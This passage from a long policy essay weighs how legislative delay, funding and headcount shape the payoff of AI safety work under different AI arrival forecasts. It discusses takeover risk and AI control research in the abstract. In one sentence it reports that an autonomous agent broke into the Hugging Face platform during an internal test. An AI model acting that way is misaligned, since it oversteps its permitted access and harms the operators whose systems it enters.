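States also face pressure from Washington. In Utah, a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the legislator has since unseated a sitting state senator.

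**Executive action** can take effect far faster than any bill. On 12 June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes outside safety audits. A White House group called the SI Force has since told developers to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's requirement begins and more than three years before the date in California's abandoned draft. But breaking a voluntary agreement is not illegal, and a president can undo a predecessor's executive order as quickly as it was issued. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months.

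**Must-pass bills.** Congress has to fund the government and passes a defence bill every year. Presidents find these bills hard to veto, so legislators can attach measures that would fail on their own. Lau and colleagues describe a push, supported by the leaders of both parties in the House, to use this year's defence bill to restrict AI chip sales to China. The method suits short provisions with broad support, but it is hard to imagine a whole licensing system passing that way. Wiblin suggests using it to fund CAISI properly, which would also shorten the wait under any later law.

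Congressional committees can question companies without passing a law. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials considered a business contact of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese asset. Huang testified before the Senate five weeks later. From January, Democrats will also have the power to issue subpoenas. Wiblin would use hearings to ask what models the companies are training now, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Answers under oath would not oblige a company to change anything, but legislators could learn from them what a law needs to cover, perhaps years before a statutory reporting system produces the same information.

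### How drafting changes the lag

A bill's drafters choose part of the delay before its duties take effect. If the SAFE AI Act's main duties started six months after signature instead of 18, they would bind in January 2028. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance that they bind in time would rise from 72% to about 81%, by interpolation. On the November forecast, it would rise from roughly 14–46% to 35–65%.

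Some bills already have shorter waits. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu wants passed before the current Congress ends in January, would require the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the department could order them to do so. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also have begun mandatory testing within 90 days. That deadline matters only if the bill passes, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as a referral to committee on 29 September 2025.

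A start date can also be too early for the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that proposed mandatory checks before release would bind only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government testers could be quicker than a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's design, since the other two bills depend on private assessors. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft bill released in June would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. If Congress provided the money before it settled the rest of the legislation, CAISI could hire and prepare in the meantime, and a six-month start would be more realistic.

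Drafters can also tie a duty to what AI can do, so that they do not have to guess the right year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation along these lines. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among them a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. Once in force, such a rule applies whether a model appears in 2027 or 2035. Somebody still has to judge when a model has reached the threshold, and under SB 53 companies define their own thresholds.

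Most current laws and bills use training compute as a substitute for capability, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The update would then face much of the legislative delay again.

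Whether a law covers internal use may matter more than any of these dates. AI companies use their new models before they sell them, and automated AI research would happen entirely inside the company. A law that applies only on release could be in force for years and still reach each model months too late. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not apply to the event that prompted it.

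Other texts cover internal use better. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked Senate leaders for such tests in September.

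### Whether early advocacy helped

In December 2024 Leicht doubted that the two years of lobbying since ChatGPT had much improved the chance of comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028. SB 1047 had failed and Biden's executive order was in danger. Advocates had asked legislators to regulate AI that did not exist yet, so the costs came before any visible benefits. Vivid warnings, especially about AI-assisted pathogens, made some officials expect harm sooner than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when it didn't come. The campaigns also created an organised opposition that would assemble faster next time. He thought moderate harms would probably raise awareness anyway, so it might have been better to wait for them and meanwhile build government institutes with technical expertise.

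Events have supported much of this. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the shift in American policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Wiblin counts the Hugging Face attacks among the events that did most to build support in Congress. Advocates caused neither event. CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, is now the likely home of federal AI regulation, roughly the role Leicht hoped such institutes would have. He acknowledged that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without large warnings first, but so far there have been warnings.

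The best reply is that a sudden chance to pass laws is of little use to people who have no bill ready. Wiblin expects that after a worse incident, willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater, and that the following days and weeks could be the most important in AI policy. He wants people to draft excellent legislation now, while there is time to think. Many of the legislators involved would know little about AI and would have to explain their votes to an angry public, so the drafts need a simple central idea as well as good definitions.

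This year offers some evidence for that. The FRONTIER Act went from part of a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations had already appeared in Biden's 2023 order and then in SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic used the same numbers in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress this autumn, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Copying a number saves little time, but these borrowings suggest that failed and modest bills supplied text for later ones.

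Leicht's criticism is mostly about campaigning, but much of the benefit here came from drafting. A lawyer can write and test a model bill without frightening officials or provoking an industry. That work uses little political goodwill and shortens the lag by one stage when an opening comes. But it can't replace the experience that legislators and their staff gain from a real fight over a bill, and some of SB 53's speed probably came from the argument over SB 1047 the year before.

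Another reply is that companies adapt before a law binds them. They have to build testing and reporting systems in advance, so a duty that starts in January 2029 could change practice in 2028 or earlier. Amodei also reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no law required it. But the evidence that legislation causes such changes is thin. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but they may have had reasons other than expected regulation. The findings also state that not every developer reported enough, and Dickens notes that companies have edited their policies to remove promises they failed to keep. Companies also can't prepare for standards that the government has not written. Early adaptation probably shortens the lag for reporting duties at cautious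 companies much more than for strict limits at reckless ones.

Weak laws can lead to stronger ones. Dickens briefly reviewed historical cases, and his impression was that this happens more often than not, though he found examples in both directions. Later environmental laws, for instance, strengthened weak early ones. California fits the pattern. Within 14 months of signing SB 53, Newsom had also signed laws on independent verification and AI auditors and was recommending a shutdown power much like the one he had helped to block in 2024. But the security incidents of 2026 explain the change equally well, and the recommendations are not yet law.

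A weak federal law could have the opposite effect if it overrode stronger state laws. Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall as written because it would have cancelled so much state legislation. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties, and Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The three bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. If the final law does the same, California could follow a modest federal law in 2027 with a stricter state law that takes effect in 2028. If it doesn't, strict rules might have to wait until Congress passes a second law.

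## How much of the whole portfolio needs a late arrival

Doctorates, supervisor training and major laws can each take three to seven years. Few people have tried to judge how much of the field's effort goes into projects this slow. *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (Dickens, 2025), a report that Rethink Priorities commissioned, makes the strongest claim. According to its summary, much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, while forecasts gave a 25–75% chance that it would arrive within 5 to 10 years. If so, transformative AI may well arrive before much of the field's work can have its full effect.

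The body of the report goes further than the summary, stating that the "large majority" of today's efforts work best if AI is at least two decades away. It gives the same 25–75% chance of arrival within five years. Rethink Priorities prepared the summary and Dickens edited it, which may explain the mismatch. Dickens adds that work with an early payoff would be neglected even if the chance of early arrival were only 10%.

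### What the claim rests on

Dickens spent three months on the report, which identifies 77 organisations but looks closely only at advocacy about existential risk from AI and at making transformative AI go well for animals. He picked these areas partly because he thought he was most likely to find promising projects there. He warns that he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis, and that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy. Nor did he sort the field's projects by how long they would take to have an effect, so "large majority" is his judgement after reading widely.

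The judgement is better supported for work on animals. Dickens found that most existing plans in this area, such as trying to make society in general care more about animals, would work only if AI arrived late. But the area accounts for less than 5% of AI safety resources, according to the summary, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the portfolio.

The report supports this with quick estimates that put funding for implementation, which includes drafting laws and persuading officials to adopt them, at less than 10% of funding for research. It also gives Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. He classified people by a snap judgement of their online biographies, and suspected that the true ratio was higher because many researchers whose work bears on US policy are based in Britain. A later post, *The current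 bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts the ratio in US AI safety at about 3.6.

Both figures compare research with advocacy, which is not the same as comparing late results with early ones. Dickens connects the two by arguing that policy research works best when a field has 10 to 20 years to write reports and slowly reach a consensus. Some policy research does work like that, but a test report on a new model can affect its release within weeks, and a campaign for a law can take years. One of Dickens's four top recommendations is a research project on animal welfare that he thinks could produce useful results in three to six months. The field could therefore hire many more advocates and still wait about as long for results.

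Saying that work is "most useful" if AI arrives late is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the work does the most good then or that it needs a late arrival to be useful at all. Nearly every lasting investment does more good the later AI arrives, because it has more years to have an effect. But a doctorate that ends in 2032 only needs AI not to arrive before about 2033. Most of the training programmes and bills discussed so far have similar requirements, and only the longest theoretical programmes clearly need 15 years or more. Dickens's claim is therefore plausible about when the work would do the most good, but it probably overstates how long the work needs, since much of the field's slow work seems to depend on a medium timeline.

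### Two people who see a different portfolio

Ord has nearly the opposite impression. His essay for Forethought recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival, but he thinks the people already working on the AI transition are preparing heavily for it, and may even have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. He isn't sure, because the full portfolio is hard to know, but he has noticed many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones.

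Pleas are weak evidence of how money is spent, because people mostly plead for what they think is missing. Dickens's report is one such plea, written because he believed the money was going elsewhere.

Levin is closer to the middle. In his essay for Multiplier, he says he isn't sure that the field's present split is far from his leverage-adjusted weights, which put 44% on the years before 2029. He doesn't base this on a count. Even if the split matches those weights, more than half of the field's effort is aimed at 2029 or later.

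Dickens and Ord may disagree partly because they use different time thresholds. Dickens worries about work that needs 15 or 20 years, whereas Ord thinks the field underrates work that needs five or more. A field full of six-year projects would fit neither description well. The portfolio has also changed since Dickens wrote in September 2025, because the largest funder has roughly tripled its spending.

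In an essay on which timelines to act on, Delaney writes that it could be interesting to analyse how the safety community divides its effort between timelines. A reader suggested a table with interventions as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough leverage estimate in each cell, to compare with where the effort goes. Nobody seems to have published the analysis or the table since.

### How to do the count

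A count starts by listing one year's grants or staff and estimating the payoff lag for each entry. A grant's end date is a bad substitute for that estimate, because a one-year grant may fund the start of a method that no company adopts until 2031, and a five-year grant may support a team whose advice a company follows next month.

Delaney offers a rough guide for the first pass. Policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and US government policy work can matter on almost any timeline. Policy work in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and longer timelines, and career and community building are best suited to those timelines too.

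Many grants then need to be split by when their benefits arrive. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years. Suppose 30% of the benefit comes from experienced people who change jobs within a year, 50% from newcomers who need two or three years, and 20% from those who eventually supervise others. The count would split the grant into $7.7 million, $12.8 million and $5.1 million at three different dates. Those percentages are made up, and someone else might choose quite different ones, so the result should be a range.

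*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows how to do this for a simpler question. It sorts about $34 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by cause and gives a low, midpoint and high figure for each category. "Various" causes, for example, received between $1.3 million and $2.9 million. The analysis covers only each organisation's work from the past two years, because many earlier grantees had recently moved into AI. A count by payoff lag would need the same rule, because an organisation founded to do slow research may have moved to quicker work.

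### What the grant data show

The best public overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The 13 funders in its main table expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total.

The bulletin groups the money by funder, and few of the funders are specialised enough to sort by how long their grants take to pay off. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which fills time-sensitive gaps, expects to give $40 million. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, expects to give $20 million. The Astralis Foundation expects to give about $100 million, much of it for building capacity in Europe and Asia and for cooperation with China, work that would fall under medium or longer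 timelines in Delaney's key. These three funders make up less than 9% of the total, and the rest of the money is spread across a mix of payoff times.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety, security and field-building but don't include a separate figure for policy advocacy, so they can't be used to update the 10% estimate in Dickens's report. One team, launched last year, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams are organised by theme and hedge across possible arrival dates. The head of this grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI arrives late, but doesn't say how much of it would still help if AI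 arrived in 2028.

Urgent spending can also take years to have an effect. Coefficient Giving is partly preparing for a possible wave of new donations, and it argues that organisations need time to hire and expand before they can use that money well. A grant made in a hurry in 2026 may therefore be meant to increase what an organisation can do in 2029.

The same post names four AI safety grants with their amounts, which is enough for a small trial count:

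- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do rigorous alignment research on a large scale
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress
- $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety

Redwood and Epoch, which account for about 45% of the $308 million, already have staff and results that people use, so it is reasonable to expect effects within two years. The mathematicians' institute, at 3%, probably needs longer. Resolution, a new research organisation, accounts for the remaining 52% and could produce something useful in 2027 or not until the 2030s. The share that needs more than two years is therefore either 3% or 55%, depending on that one grant. The funder chose these examples to show its ambition,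 so they are not a fair sample, but the timing of the largest grants would be just as hard to predict in a full count.

Public grant records are also too incomplete for a full count. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million in AI and related grants for 2026 when most of the year had passed, and did not include the Resolution grant. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

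Counting grants instead of dollars would be a worse measure. BlueDot's 1,276 grants total $9.15 million, or about $7,000 each. They would dominate the count, though the Resolution grant alone is worth more than 17 times as much as all of them combined.

### What the headcounts show

Staff are easier to sort by type of work. The 2025 headcount of about 1,100 people lists a category for each organisation, and the table groups the technical ones. The last column is a rough judgement.

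| Technical work in 2025 | Staff | Likely payoff lag |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 100 | Up to two years |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | Mostly up to two years |
| Security, control and monitoring of models' reasoning | 36 | Up to two years |
| Interpretability | 122 | Mixed |
| General safety research, including some training programmes | 210 | Mixed |
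| Other areas, such as systems of several interacting AIs | 57 | Mixed |
| Theory and value learning | 17 | Many years |

On this sorting, about 35% of technical staff do work with a short lag and 3% do work with a very long one. The other 62% could belong to either group, so the share of staff whose work needs more than about two years is between 3% and 65%. Anthropic's interpretability team, with 40 people in the headcount, now aims for results within 18 months. Moving that team to the short group lowers the top of the range to 59%.

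These figures make it unlikely that a large majority of technical work needs two decades. Theory is the only category that clearly does, and it is tiny. The figures are consistent with a large minority, or even a small majority, needing four to eight years.

Green-Lowe's ratio depends heavily on how people are labeled. The nontechnical half of the headcount lists 161 people under research and 79 under advocacy, or two to one. Another 223 are listed under "governance", which covers both think tanks and government offices that carry out policy. Counting all of them as researchers would raise the ratio to nearly five to one.

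The headcount probably makes the field look slower than it is, because it misses many people inside AI companies, where much of the work probably has a short lag. Anthropic alone is now moving more than twice as many technical staff to safety work as the headcount listed there in 2025. The headcount also misses academics who work on safety without calling it that, and including them would make the field look slower.

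### A worked example

Take an invented portfolio that spends 40% of its money on projects that pay off by January 2029, 40% on projects that pay off by January 2033 and 20% on projects that pay off by January 2037. Assume for now that a dollar does the same amount of good in each group if the project is in time. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the in-time chances are 72%, 37% and 24%, so the portfolio keeps

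0.4 × 72% + 0.4 × 37% + 0.2 × 24% = 48%

of its value. The earliest projects receive 40% of the money and supply about 60% of the value that remains.

The table shows how the results change if the estimated lags are wrong. The figures for Ord's distribution use chances of about 90%, 72% and 55% that the work is done in time. The last two percentages are interpolated.

| Assumption | Shares paying off by 2029, 2033 and 2037 | Value kept, Kokotajlo | Value kept, Ord |
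|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 40%, 40%, 20% | 48% | 76% |
| Half of the 2033 work is ready by 2029 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 55% | 79% |
| Half of the 2029 work slips to 2033 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 41% | 72% |
| Half of the 2029 work slips to 2033, and half of the 2033 work to 2037 | 20%, 40%, 40% | 39% | 69% |

Even quite large errors in the lags change the result by less than 10 percentage points, while switching from one forecaster to the other changes it by 24 to 31 points. Two people could therefore agree on every entry in a careful count of grants and still disagree about whether most of the portfolio's value is at risk.

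The forecast by Lifland and colleagues from November 2026 is less favorable. Extended through 2028, it gives the earliest group only a 14–46% chance of being in time. That group would then contribute 6 to 18 percentage points, and the later groups would add little.

Read literally, Dickens's claim would also give a much worse result. If 80% of the work became useful only after 2040 and the rest by January 2029, the portfolio would keep at most about a third of its value on Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures. The headcount gives little reason to think the real portfolio looks like that.

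Slow projects may also do more good per dollar when they finish in time, as Ord argues for projects that compound. Suppose the 2033 projects are worth twice as much per dollar as the 2029 ones, and the 2037 projects three times as much. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the portfolio then keeps 40% of its potential value, down from 48%. But that potential value is 80% larger, so the expected good rises by about half. A portfolio that loses most of its potential value to early arrival can therefore still be a better choice than a quicker one that loses little.

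## Whether to move effort to earlier payoffs: the arguments and replies

A funder who accepts those figures may still want to move money from slower projects to quicker ones. The usual arguments for doing so are mostly about leverage, so they can hold even if AI is more likely to arrive late than early. Each argument has a serious reply, and which is stronger often depends on the kind of work.

### Early work must happen now and late work can wait

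The most common argument runs as follows:

1. If transformative AI arrives within three years, only work done in those three years can help.
2. If it arrives in 2040, people can still do the necessary work in the 2030s.
3. So people should prepare for early arrival now, and turn to late arrival if AI has not come by then.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2029 or the end of 2035, and a team starts work in January 2027. If the team spends its first three years preparing only for early arrival, it will still have six years to prepare for late arrival. Even a team that wanted to prepare equally for both dates should therefore begin with the earlier one.

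The reply is that the second premise fails for serial work, whose steps must be done in order, so that more people or money cannot shorten it much. *A note about differential technological development* gives an invented example in which aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of that work, 900 person-years can be split into five-year pieces that many people do in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish the long pieces. The essay uses the example to criticise research that brings AI closer, but starting the long pieces two years late would have the same effect.

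In the same example, the reply fails if AI is ten years away. Nobody would finish the long pieces even by starting today, so there is little reason to hurry unless AI systems can take over half-finished theory, as Nesov hopes. Serial work is urgent only if it has a reasonable chance of being ready in time and waiting would greatly reduce that chance.

People also disagree about which research is serial. The essay classes theory and the search for the right concepts as serial, and observation of current models as parallel. A commenter argued that researchers may need the results of parallel work to know which problems deserve their time. The commenter added that engineers can divide up their work much more easily than theorists can, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. Someone replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large teams will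 become useful once somebody has worked out how to approach it.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to do different kinds of work on existential risk, Ord gave four reasons to do some work early: it can correct the direction of the whole effort, improve people's skills, grow the movement, or begin a long sequence of steps. He was least certain of the last, because examples from business suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead. Growth and training are probably better examples of work that cannot wait. A three-year pause in recruiting could leave the field in 2035 with half the people it would otherwise have had.

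When one person plans to do both a quick project and a slow one, the order matters a lot. Suppose the quick project takes two years, the slow one takes six, and each would do the same amount of good if finished in time. The person starts the first project in January 2027 and the second as soon as the first is done. The last two columns add the two projects' chances of being finished in time, so 2.0 would mean that both were certain to be. Some of the chances are interpolated.

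| Order | Quick project ready | Slow project ready | Expected value, Kokotajlo (early 2026) | Expected value, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project first | January 2029 | January 2035 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Slow project first | January 2035 | January 2033 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Starting with the slow project is better only if it is more than about six times as valuable as the quick one on Kokotajlo's distribution, or three times on Ord's. Because the slow project takes three times as long, it has to do about twice as much good per year of work on Kokotajlo's distribution, but only slightly more on Ord's. The argument that late work can wait is therefore strong for someone who expects AI soon but weak for someone who shares Ord's forecast. A field of a few thousand people can also do both kinds of project at once.

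### Early arrival is more neglected

If AI arrives in 2028, today's small field will have done most of the safety work, whereas by 2040 governments and many more companies will probably have spent years on the problem. Extra work tends to do more good where others have done less, so an hour spent preparing for 2028 should be worth more than one spent preparing for 2040.

The reply is that the resources of people already worried also grow. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage*, a copy of Forethought's leverage note that includes the footnotes, gives the figures behind the growth rate of 10–25% a year. The number of effective altruists grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020. The money they had committed grew by about 24% a year up to 2021, excluding the fortune from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. Delaney adds that many people in the field are young, and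 will have more senior jobs and more influence if AI arrives late.

Growth in the field supports both sides of this dispute. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times as large after eight years. If each doubling of total work halves the value of an extra hour, an hour of research done today for a 2035 arrival is worth about a sixth as much as an hour done for a 2027 arrival. But an hour of recruiting today, if its effects also grow at 25% a year, produces about six hours of work by 2035. The two effects cancel, so recruiting for 2035 does as much good as research for 2027. On these assumptions, neglectedness is a reason to put off research meant for a late arrival, but not recruiting.

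The cancellation works only if the field's growth comes from its own recruiting. When growth comes from outside, later work becomes less valuable and the recruiter gains nothing to offset the loss. Much of the growth in 2026 came from outside, as security incidents and startling results alarmed legislators and the public. This strengthens the case for early work. Influence is also likely to become harder to gain as companies and governments compete to shape AI policy, so some of it may be worth seeking now.

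### The near future is easier to predict

People can already name the companies most likely to build transformative AI if it arrives in 2028, the techniques those companies would probably use, and most of the officials who would have to respond. Plans based on known circumstances are more likely to work than plans based on guesses, so effort aimed at 2028 should succeed more often. Greenblatt, whose arguments Levin summarises in Multiplier, adds that people find it easier and more productive to work on a danger that is concrete and close.

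In a 2014 essay, Ord calls the difficulty of planning far ahead "nearsightedness" and suggests that it can greatly reduce the value of early work. A researcher who works on a distant problem may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done later with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

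The main reply, from his more recent essay for Forethought, is that a late arrival would happen in a different world, where other approaches are possible. If AI has put a tenth of workers out of a job by 2035, voters may demand rules that no legislature would pass today. Delaney argues more narrowly that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen have a reason to aim for later dates. Ord advises anyone who takes late arrival seriously to be more open to plans that could not work now. He would also be less willing to compromise his values to please the people who currently run companies and governments, because they may not be in charge when it matters.

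This reply shows that there will be opportunities later, but it does not help anyone identify them now. Someone who writes a detailed treaty for the politics of 2035 is still mostly guessing. Money, political influence and trained people are safer investments because they can be directed at whatever turns out to be important, as Ord also noted in 2014. The difficulty of prediction is therefore a reason to aim specific plans at early dates, but a much weaker reason to do the same with flexible resources.

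When Ord wrote that essay, surveys of experts suggested that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended about a decade of mostly growth, skill-building and course correction, followed by more direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule the balance should now be moving towards direct work.

### Most of the risk may lie in early arrival

Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may still think that an early arrival would be dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before 2030, and that the chance of a takeover is 30% if it does and 5% if it arrives later. The total risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%, and early arrival accounts for 6 of those 10 percentage points. On these invented numbers, a person who mainly wants to prevent a takeover should prepare mostly for early arrival, even though it is only 20% likely. Delaney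 calls this firefighting, and gives the example of someone whose typical disaster happens at a date by which there is only a 20% chance that AI has arrived.

Delaney also gives the reply that if success is nearly hopeless when AI arrives early, effort should go to the cases where success is still possible. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing as if the cards you need are still to come.

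An S-shaped curve can describe both positions. In a common version, the chance of success rises slowly when preparation is very poor, quickly when the outcome is uncertain, and slowly again when success is almost assured. An improvement that raises a 50% chance of success to 51% would then raise a 1% chance to only about 1.04%. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late should therefore concentrate on late arrival, unless early arrival is more than about 25 times as likely. For someone who puts those chances at 70% and 95%, the same improvement adds about 0.8 percentage points if AI arrives early and 0.2 if it arrives late, so their leverage is about four times as great in the early case. The firefighting argument therefore works for people who are moderately worried about early arrival, but not for those who think success would then be very unlikely.

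*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 model, uses an S-shaped curve to calculate how fast a single funder should spend on research and on influence over AI developers. If the median AGI arrival date is 2030, the best rate during the 2020s averages roughly 25–35% of the funder's capital a year, and is highest if safety is hard. If the median is 2050, the best rate is roughly 5–15%, and is lowest if safety is hard, because the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. The paper estimates that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year.

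They also looked for cases in which a funder who expects AI soon should still save money in case it arrives late. Such cases were rare because the chance of success had to be low at first but able to rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, and influence could not become too expensive in the meantime. So a bad outlook is not enough by itself to justify saving.

The spending rates are much less reliable. The creators guessed many of the inputs, assumed the returns to spending follow the same rules throughout, and say the model handles outsiders' research poorly. Under the older model of how fast donors should spend, the best rate also rises when AI is closer but stays much lower.

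People who think early arrival would be very dangerous can also try to make it less likely. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought thought the field put too much effort into solving alignment and too little into buying time. The commenter had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon, and the best answer they could find was to pause AI development. A slowdown would help serial work most, because that work is short of time.

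### It is easier to switch from short plans to long ones

If forecasts are uncertain, it seems safer to start with the short plan, because a team that prepares for 2028 can make a new plan if AI has not arrived by then, whereas a team that prepares for 2040 cannot if AI arrives in 2028. In a comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt makes a related argument. He expects work on early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, and thinks work on late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early. He concludes that most people, or at least most of the field's skilled labour, should focus on short timelines.

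Much of this argument repeats the claim that late work can wait, so counting both in full would count the shared part twice. The same exception applies to both. Delaney acknowledges that nobody can build a community in a hurry at the end.

The argument also assumes that people will switch. Suppose a funder always expects AI in about three years, so it never starts anything that takes six. If AI arrives in 2038, that funder will have passed over six-year projects every year since 2026, although each decision looked sensible at the time. A funder can guard against this by deciding in advance what share of its budget slow projects will get, or what evidence would make it change its plans.

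A fear of looking foolish may also make the short plan seem safer than it is. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good as a common mistake. A student can easily imagine sitting in a seminar when AI takes over research, and the thought is equally unpleasant whether the chance is 5% or 50%, but those chances should lead to very different decisions.

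### What a 30% chance of early arrival can justify

In early 2025 Lintz, writing about strategy for AI governance, claimed that even a 30% chance of arrival within four years could be enough to make early arrival a top priority. Lintz reasoned that early scenarios come first and that preparing for them often takes little away from preparing for later ones. Whether 30% is enough depends mostly on how much preparing for early scenarios does take away from preparing for later ones.

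Suppose a short-term plan is worth E if AI arrives early. If AI arrives late, the plan is worth some fraction k of L, the value of a plan designed for late arrival. To keep the comparison simple, suppose the long-term plan is worthless if AI arrives early. With a 30% chance of early arrival, the short-term plan is better when

0.3 × E + 0.7 × k × L > 0.7 × L

The table shows how large E has to be, as a multiple of L, for the short-term plan to break even.

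| Chance of early arrival | Short-term plan keeps nothing if AI is late (k = 0) | It keeps half (k = 0.5) | It keeps four-fifths (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the two plans are equally valuable in the cases they were designed for, a 30% chance of AI arriving early is enough to justify the short-term plan, as long as that plan keeps at least 57% of the long-term plan's value when AI arrives late. If it keeps none, it has to be more than twice as valuable when AI arrives early as the long-term plan is when AI arrives late. Lintz's claim is therefore reasonable for work that lasts, such as a good method of testing models, but doubtful for work that soon goes out of date, such as briefing the current White House staff.

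People can easily overestimate k. A testing method from 2027 may still be in use in 2035, but if AI arrives that late, somebody else would probably have invented the method by 2030 anyway. A reader of Ord's Global Priorities Project essay similarly objected to claims about early work, arguing that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only the harder ones for others, who then contribute less.

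The 30% figure also depends on the forecaster. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution gives 28% by January 2029, close to Lintz's number, but Ord's gives about 10%. With Ord's figure, two equally valuable plans would break even only if the short-term one kept 89% of the long-term one's value, which few plans would.

### Forethought's estimate for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Most of these arguments concern how much a person can reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In January 2026 Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor pointed out in their note for Forethought that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would then be. They distinguish two ways of having an impact:

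- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover
- trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Value runs from 0, for a future after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best future that anyone could achieve.

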